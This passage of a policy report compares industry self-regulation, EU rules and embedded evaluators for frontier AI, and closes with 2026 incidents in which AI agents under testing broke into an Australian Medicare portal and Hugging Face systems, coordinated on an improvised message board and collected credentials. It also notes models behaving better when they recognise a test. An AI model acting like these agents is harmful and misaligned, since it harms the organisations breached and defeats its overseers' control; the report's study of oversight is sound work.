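Google, OpenAI and Anthropic evidently want something stronger, since they are planning the separate standards body described earlier, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan reports that they would have preferred federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

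李 relays more of The Information's reporting in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether it should test models itself or how to divide that work with the US government's testing centre. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, though the authority's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

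Nobody has said what the AI authority could do to a company that failed to meet its standards. FINRA, the model for the authority, can fine brokers or bar them from the business because American law requires most brokers to belong to it and a federal agency supervises its rules. An AI authority with the same structure but no law behind it would have very little of FINRA's power.

### China's AI Industry Alliance

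China's AI Industry Alliance is older than the Forum and closer to the state. Several ministries backed its creation in 2017, and a research institute under the industry ministry runs its secretariat. Its members include universities and research institutes as well as companies, so it is only partly an industry body.

Its safety commitments of December 2024, which DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other companies signed, resemble Western ones. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and research frontier risks. But unlike the Seoul commitments, these don't include a promise to define an intolerable risk or to stop if a company reaches one. As with the Forum, the public has few ways to check compliance.

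Neither organisation has announced a formal link with the other, but they have some indirect contact. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed both the Seoul commitments and the Alliance's, and employees of Forum members and Chinese companies contributed to the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. The Forum's planned pilot with other frontier developers could in principle include a Chinese one. That would be awkward while members use the Forum to track attempts, allegedly by Chinese companies, to copy their models. A first exchange would have to avoid that subject and focus on something both sides want to stop, such as criminals misusing open-weight models.

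### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

Nuclear operators have taken industry cooperation much further than AI developers have. On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of mistakes by plant staff led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, temporarily shut down other reactors of the same make, and utilities cancelled plants they had ordered. By the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American nuclear operator joined.

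In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that US nuclear companies accepted inspections they would otherwise have resisted because they feared the effects of each other's accidents. Managers believed that another serious accident anywhere in the country could turn the public against all of them. Careful companies therefore had a reason to find out what their neighbours were doing and to complain if they were careless.

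INPO's peer reviews work roughly like this:

1. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people spends some two weeks at a plant. It includes INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators.
2. The team watches employees run the control room, do repairs and practise for emergencies, and compares what it sees with INPO's standards.
3. It discusses its findings with the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and the company responds with a plan.
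4. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The industry's chief executives meet every year and learn how the plants compare, which is uncomfortable for anyone at the bottom.

A poor INPO grade can cost a utility money as well as embarrass it. The insurer that the utilities jointly own requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The regulator can also fine a company or close its plant.

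INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting much improvement. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board and blamed the company's senior management, and the chief executive soon left. INPO helped bring about that departure, but only after the regulator had closed the plant.

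American plants did get better. The typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and about once in 1990. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the regulator also tightened its rules and the operators gained experience. Since every operator joined, there are no non-members to compare them with. INPO and the regulator also both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

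The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) took the idea abroad after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded it in Moscow in 1989, and almost every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs, including American, Russian and Chinese ones. Companies from rival countries can evidently inspect each other's plants, at least when the inspectors are watching how people work and don't need design secrets.

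WANO has less power than INPO because no single regulator or insurer backs it. Its reviews were voluntary at first and did not adequately cover plant design or preparation for severe accidents. The Japanese company that ran the Fukushima plant was a member when a tsunami led to three meltdowns there in 2011. WANO then widened its reviews and told members to accept one at least every four years.

### Responsible Care

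The chemical industry also organised after a disaster. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American chemical trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as pollution and plant safety. But they assessed their own compliance, no outsider had to verify the results, and in the programme's first decade the association didn't expel anyone for breaking the codes.

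Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They studied about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using a federal database in which plants report the toxic chemicals they release. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. A company's score was the difference between its plants' actual and expected emissions.

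Members improved more slowly than non-members. They also tended to be dirtier than comparable companies when they joined, so they should have had more room to improve. King and Lenox suggest that without sanctions a company can join for the reputation and then do little.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicated this result with two 2013 papers, both covering 1988 to 2001. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* they found that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution from members' plants by about 16%. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* they found that it cut the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds. Both results depend on statistical assumptions about which companies would have joined anyway, and the second effect seems almost too large to believe.

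If both are right, weak sanctions alone can't explain the programme's failure on pollution, because they were equally weak for accidents. Rees's argument can explain the difference. An explosion makes the news and frightens people who live near any chemical plant, whereas few people notice if one company's routine emissions fall a little more slowly than its competitors'. Members may have worked on preventing accidents because an accident at one company could hurt all of them.

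### Judging AI by the conditions that made INPO work

Four conditions separate the two industries.

| Condition | American nuclear operators | American chemical companies in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| An accident at one firm hurts all | Yes, through regulators and public fear | Yes for explosions, hardly for routine pollution |
| Inspectors see inside | Teams watch the work for two weeks | Companies assessed themselves |
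| Someone can punish | The regulator, the insurer and other chief executives | The association could expel members but did not |
| Nearly every producer belongs | All operators | Many large producers, but a minority of all companies |

Inspection and punishment can partly replace each other. In the worked example with six firms that bear half the loss, a firm that secretly dropped the precaution gained 1.58. If inspectors catch cheating half the time, a penalty of 3.2 is enough to deter it. If they catch it one time in ten, the penalty has to be nearly 16, eight times the cost of the precaution. Expulsion from an industry body that mostly publishes guidance is unlikely to cost a firm that much.

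An accident at one AI developer can hurt the others to some extent, much more if it frightens governments than if it is an ordinary one. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website, Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate safety duties for all frontier AI companies operating there, with a new regulator to enforce them (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). But when the US government objected to Anthropic's models in June, its order covered only Anthropic. Customers can also leave a developer they no longer trust for a competitor, so one company's accident may bring business to another.

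A government could strengthen an industry body by making its members share the cost of accidents. Under American law, if a nuclear accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every other operator has to contribute, and can currently be charged more than $150 million per reactor. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to worry about the others' carelessness.

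Inspection is improving. On 3 December the six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Anthropic has also begun letting evaluators work inside the company. Neither is peer inspection. Elon Musk's proposal that competing developers test one another's models before release comes closer (Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026)).

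I would not expect INPO's use of peers to transfer easily, though.

American utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer on loan from another utility was not working for a competitor. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a great deal that OpenAI could use. The inspectors would therefore have to be permanent staff of the industry body, with limits on which developers they could work for afterwards.

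The weakest part of working through an industry body is punishment. The Forum's published rules include no penalties, the planned authority's powers are undecided, and no insurer has the leverage over AI developers that the utilities' insurer has over its members. Governments can punish developers, as the US government's order to Anthropic showed, but no rule connects such an order to an industry body's findings.

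No current or planned industry body includes the leading developers of both the United States and China. Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta still belongs to the Forum, which suggests that the Forum requires little of its members. Dario Amodei concluded in his second essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)).

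On this evidence, an AI industry body can help members exchange warnings and write standards, which they want to do anyway, but it is not yet equipped to catch or correct a member that neglects safety.

### Would the body serve the public or its members?

Critics expect large developers to shape the rules to their own advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture" because its fixed costs would weigh most on companies with many small custom models. His argument is at least as strong against standards that the large developers write themselves. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the new authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers. The Forum's missing advisory board also makes it harder to defend against the charge of capture.

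The best reply is the example of INPO, which criticised its members harshly even though they paid for it and governed it. Companies that fear each other's accidents want a strict inspector. Most of the people who understand frontier models best also work for the developers. In the United States, the immediate alternative to an industry body may be no common standard. The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government got further involved.

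The reply has some merit, but it relies on the record of INPO, which had a regulator behind it. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential. When a public interest group sued to obtain some that the regulator held, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could withhold them. Confidentiality probably made operators more candid, but it meant the public could judge INPO only by its results.

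Several observations could show which side is right about AI:

- Whether the body ever rules against one of its founders, and whether that founder then delays or changes a product. A body that only finds fault with small companies is probably captured.
- Whether a new standard requires anything its authors weren't already doing. Anyone can compare it with their published safety frameworks from the month before.
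- What compliance costs a small developer as a share of its revenue, and whether the requirements depend on how dangerous its models are.
- Whether members improve faster than non-members on a measure that the body doesn't control.

King and Lenox could make that last comparison because a federal database covered both members and non-members. AI has no equivalent, but a government institute could create one by recording, for example, how many hours its testers need to get round each major model's safeguards. With so few developers, the results would never be as firm as those for 1,500 chemical companies. The institute would also need to start before the new authority opens, so that it has earlier scores to compare.

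## Combining the channels

When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, it relied on its own judgement and a tip from Amazon. No law had set out Anthropic's duties beforehand, and the order did not depend on an independent inspector's findings. In a mixed arrangement, states set the duty and the penalty, firms or private bodies contribute their knowledge and do part of the work, and someone independent checks the result.

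Company accounting works this way. The law requires listed companies to publish accurate accounts, accountants write most of the detailed rules, and private auditors check the figures. In the United States, a public board created by Congress in 2002 inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. Under INTELSAT's paired agreements and the steering committees over the nuclear scientists, officials similarly set the terms and specialists worked within them.

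This division suits AI because developers have the knowledge and states have the power. Proposals differ most on the difficult part, which is how to reach a developer in another country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries and restricting trade with uncertified ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines national rules with an international agency, a treaty on chips and an allied project to build frontier models. The European Union has a code that firms can sign and a law backed by fines. In October 2026, Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI announced a similar programme in November, although no law requires either company to do so.

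| Design | Who sets the rule | Who inspects | What happens on breach | How it reaches foreign firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying countries | An international body sets minimum standards, and countries put them into law | National regulators inspect firms, and the body inspects the regulators | The country loses its certificate and some of its trade | Through their own government |
| Belfield's package | National law, harmonised by an agency | Regulators, private auditors and the agency | The firm or country loses access to advanced chips | Through chip exports |
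| EU law and code | EU law sets the duties, and the code gives the detail | The European AI Office, with outside evaluators | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model | Through sales in Europe |
| Embedded evaluators and auditors | Mostly the developer, by contract | Nonprofits or companies that the developer chooses | Bad publicity | Only if the foreign firm invites them |

### Certifying countries

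Trager and colleagues borrow from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, doesn't inspect airlines. It audits the national authorities that do, and other countries decide what to do about a bad result. Their AI version would work like this:

1. An international organisation sets minimum standards for how a country must oversee AI.
2. Each country passes its own law and sets up its own regulator.
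3. The organisation checks whether the regulator has the powers and staff it needs and actually uses them.
4. Member countries ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, or were made with it. They can also refuse to sell those countries the chips and other inputs for AI.

Mexico's airlines came under such pressure in 2021, when the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards. It barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States until the authority improved, which took more than two years. The restriction applied to careful and careless airlines alike, so all of them had a reason to press their government for a better regulator.

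For AI, a further attraction is that the international inspectors can interview the regulator's staff and read its decisions without needing access to a model or its weights. A government might accept foreign inspectors at a ministry even if it would refuse them at a company's data centre.

But Mexico could do little harm to the United States in return. If the organisation withdrew the certificate of the United States or China, its members would have to restrict trade with one of their largest partners, and most would probably find a reason not to. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country had designed a car part with an AI model. The export side of the scheme is easier to police, because chips are physical objects and few companies make the best ones.

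### Belfield's package

Belfield relies mainly on that control over exports. His national rules would apply to training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to notify their government before such a run, protect the weights from theft, report how they use large data centres, and share safety test results. Each duty could become stricter over time. Notification, for instance, could become a risk assessment and eventually a requirement for approval. A government could bar a company from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips unless the company accepted the rules.

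An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regimes the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a joint public–private project.

Belfield also describes a way to check whether a data centre's chips are in use without seeing what they are computing. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a chip picked at random. If the chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run.

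The package relies on a concentrated supply chain. According to Belfield, each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He acknowledges that his plan would be much less attractive if adding computing power stopped improving models, or if developers could train them with far less of it or across scattered sites. Some of the national rules he started from are also gone, including the American executive order on reporting large training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

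China is the bigger problem. The chip treaty would turn American export restrictions, which Beijing regards as hostile, into a permanent condition of trade. It would not affect chips that Chinese companies already own or make themselves. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the allied project, by which time China might have started its own project in response. The allied project would also make governments part-owners of the developer they are supposed to regulate.

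The parts don't all depend on each other, though. A country can require usage reports and notice of large training runs now, and get most of the benefit at home even if countries never negotiate a chip treaty.

### The EU code of practice as an international lever

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The heaviest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

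The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the code of practice supplies it. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter gives the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. It must report the most urgent incidents, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within two days.

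Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, have its own experts test a model, and order a developer to withdraw it.

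These rules can help people outside Europe, because developers rarely build a separate frontier model for each market. If the AI Office's questions lead a company to fix a dangerous weakness, users in Brazil or Kenya get the fixed model too. But their governments don't automatically learn what the weakness was, because the AI Office has to protect companies' confidential information.

The EU has the least leverage over companies that can do without the European market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, blaming uncertainty over EU rules, and in 2025 it refused to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used only about a third of the training computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can still classify such a model as a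 systemic risk on other grounds, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company that has no assets in Europe and only publishes its model weights online.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started and that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture would also take part. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November.

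| Developer | Assessor | What it examines | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from its models, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | How models behave, including under attack | Less access than METR |
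| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff say |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and the monitoring of models | Confined to an agreed scope |
| OpenAI | Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
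| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has the widest access at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

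Sam Altman had promised OpenAI's assessors access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce does not have this. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI.

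Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without the company's advance approval. This will probably deter employees who want to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

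Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but fell short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the objection is sound because assessments made with different access are hard to compare. Transluce will partly address this problem by publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

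Payment also varies. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, but developers let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but pays it nothing. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against other significant business ties. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people who run the joint business may still not welcome a harsh report.

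METR has already shown that an unpaid evaluator can contradict a developer, even one about to sell shares to the public. On 5 November it published two reports on Anthropic. One drew on internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, and the other reviewed its August risk report. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

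Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He added that the study was separate from the embedded evaluators. His argument against publication is reasonable, but a government institute could still read the unredacted version and say whether it agreed with METR.

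At OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no public authority is entitled to them. The White House Accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors, but the Accord is also voluntary, so it won't create such a right. Amodei's proposed law would make embedded evaluators compulsory, and it would need to specify who receives their full reports and what happens after a bad one.

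### One test in three places

Suppose an American and a Chinese developer both plan to release a model in Europe next spring. The European AI Office wants comparable results on how good each model is at breaking into computer networks. The closest precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models under a common process. But METR and all four companies are American. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give METR such access, so the AI Office would need a laboratory in each country.

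1. The AI Office publishes the test. Both laboratories use the same tasks and tools, allow the same number of attempts, and run everything with the model's safeguards on and then off.
2. Each laboratory tries the test on an open-weight model that both can download. If their scores differ by more than an agreed margin, they find out why before going further.
3. Each developer gives its home laboratory access to the new model some weeks before release.
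4. The laboratories send their results to the AI Office, which picks some of the tasks at random and watches the laboratories repeat them.
5. The AI Office decides whether to ask for changes, and publishes a summary that uses the same scale for both models.

The number of attempts a test allows can greatly change its result. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will solve it in 10% of tests that allow a single attempt, but in about 65% of tests that allow ten. A laboratory could make a dangerous model look fairly harmless, without falsifying anything, by allowing only a few attempts.

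Some tasks are repeated because each laboratory may want its own country's model to look safe. If a laboratory falsified 20 of 100 results, a random sample of ten would include at least one falsified result about 90% of the time.

| Who discloses | What | To whom | What they keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | Use of the unreleased model, and its own test results | The American laboratory | Weights and training methods |
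| Chinese developer | The same | The Chinese laboratory | The same |
| Both laboratories | Scores, test conditions and anything they could not examine | The AI Office | Records that show how to carry out an attack |
| The AI Office | A summary of both results | The public and other governments | Details that would help attackers |

Neither developer learns anything about the other's model before the summary appears. The American side is fairly close to current practice. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. For GPT-5, outside tests covered offensive cyber abilities, deception and the planning of laboratory work, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. Chinese developers must file a security assessment with their own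 government before offering a chatbot to the public, but that assessment deals largely with forbidden content. The Chinese laboratory might first have to build the capacity for this kind of test.

Washington could break the chain with another order like the one in June, unless it had licensed the European testers in advance. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to hand data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, and Beijing might treat the AI Office as such a body. Getting approval once, for the format of the results, would be easier than requesting it for every model.

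The test might also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. The AI Office would therefore learn something about the danger of releasing the models but very little about the danger inside the two companies. Testing earlier versions as well would help, but developers guard them more closely.

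Even if everything works, the AI Office can't treat the two models equally after release. An order to withdraw a model works only if the model runs on the developer's own computers, and the Chinese company may publish its model's weights. The AI Office therefore has to finish its work on an open-weight model before release, and the developer may not want to wait.

### Repairing the usual failures

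With three parties involved, each may assume that another is responsible. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and those employees did not make clear to the regulator how powerful a new flight-control system was. Foreign authorities relied heavily on the American certificate. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Afterwards, Congress required the regulator to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and European officials did more of their own checks before letting the aircraft fly again.

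An AI arrangement can avoid some of this by assigning each decision to one named party. The developer stays liable for its model whatever the evaluator reports. The evaluator is responsible for the accuracy of its report. The regulator has to accept or reject a release in writing by a fixed date, so it can't later claim it was only informed.

An auditor that depends on its client is harder to deal with. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned $25 million for auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million for other services. The 2002 reform stopped auditors from selling many of those services to the companies they audit. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), supports going further. Factories there had to hire their own pollution auditors, who tended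 to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

Developers could pay into a similar fund, and a government institute could repeat some of the evaluators' tests. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would be less useful because few organisations can do the work, and METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Smokestack readings are also much easier to verify than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive.

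Lawmakers can cause trouble by copying a private standard into law. In 1975 American regulators began using the ratings of a few private agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. The use of ratings spread to other rules, and investors came to need them whether or not the ratings were any good. In 2010, after the agencies had given top ratings to mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis, Congress told regulators to remove the ratings from their rules.

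Standards for AI evaluators are at the stage where a law could make use of them. OpenAI has published principles for assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before they publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). METR's rival proposal, summarised by Reuters, calls for private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Neither has been tested much in practice. A law could require independent assessment and let the regulator approve a dated version of a standard that expires after about two years. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission change its 10²⁵ threshold without a new law.

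Countries without AI developers may lose out under all four designs. They could lose trade under certification, although they had little say in the standards and can't easily afford the regulator needed to meet them. Small states face the same problem in aviation, and several in East Africa share a safety agency because none could employ enough inspectors alone. Belfield's proposed agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI as well as police it. Reserved seats like those on the IAEA's board would give these countries a say. A cheaper certificate would also help. If nobody in a country trains large models, its government could just report each year on any big data centres there and in return get the same incident warnings as everyone else.

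## Testing the design: who was told about the AI incidents of 2026

Countries that accept common rules in return for incident warnings need to know how soon a warning would reach them. Three cases from 2026 give some idea. In each, AI agents got into other organisations' computers while the agents' developer, OpenAI or Anthropic, was training or testing them.

### An email to Services Australia

In June OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on nearly 100 pages of government emails and texts.

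| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal, and nobody notices | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of earlier runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
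| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness is real | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | More than 95 |

The breach happened on 18 June by American clocks, so some accounts put the gap before the email at 84 days.

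OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but he now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

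OpenAI's email described what the agent had read and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", which may help explain why the agency checked the weakness before alerting the rest of the government.

No Australian law specifically required AI developers to report such an incident, and in October the government was still considering such a law. The Frontier Model Forum passes warnings between developers, so it had no channel for warning Services Australia. Australia belongs to the international network of AI institutes, but its institute learned of the incident no sooner than the prime minister's office did.

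If Australia had required notice within 15 days of discovery, the email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. With a three-day limit, it would have arrived 26 days earlier. These estimates assume that OpenAI would have obeyed and that it discovered the breach on 12 August rather than before. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days in which nobody knew about the breach.

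### Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did

Staff at Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets, knew they had an intruder several days before OpenAI realised that the intruder belonged to OpenAI.

| Date | Who knew, and whom they told |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
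| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's on-call staff to a cyber evaluation, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails, tells the software's supplier about a flaw, and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face detects and stops them that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, having also reported the attack to law enforcement |
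| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports |

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model was behind it. Public monitoring did not help identify the model. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry dated 20 July, named no developer.

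The first intrusion took place on 11 July, and OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations nine days later. Each had held part of the evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials that its own agents had collected.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings about its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some and failed to act on others. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Its on-call staff had linked the message board to a cyber evaluation on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July, and who could have stopped the tests, did not know the board existed.

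Outsiders can't fully check this part of the story. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI set the period they could examine, which began on 26 June, and its own investigation process was out of scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff knew in May. METR also disclosed that it had drafted the report with the possibility in mind that developers might stop inviting outside researchers to investigate serious incidents, which is a good reason not to depend on invitations.

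California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law defines such incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The legal research group LawAI thought it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered any existing reporting law.

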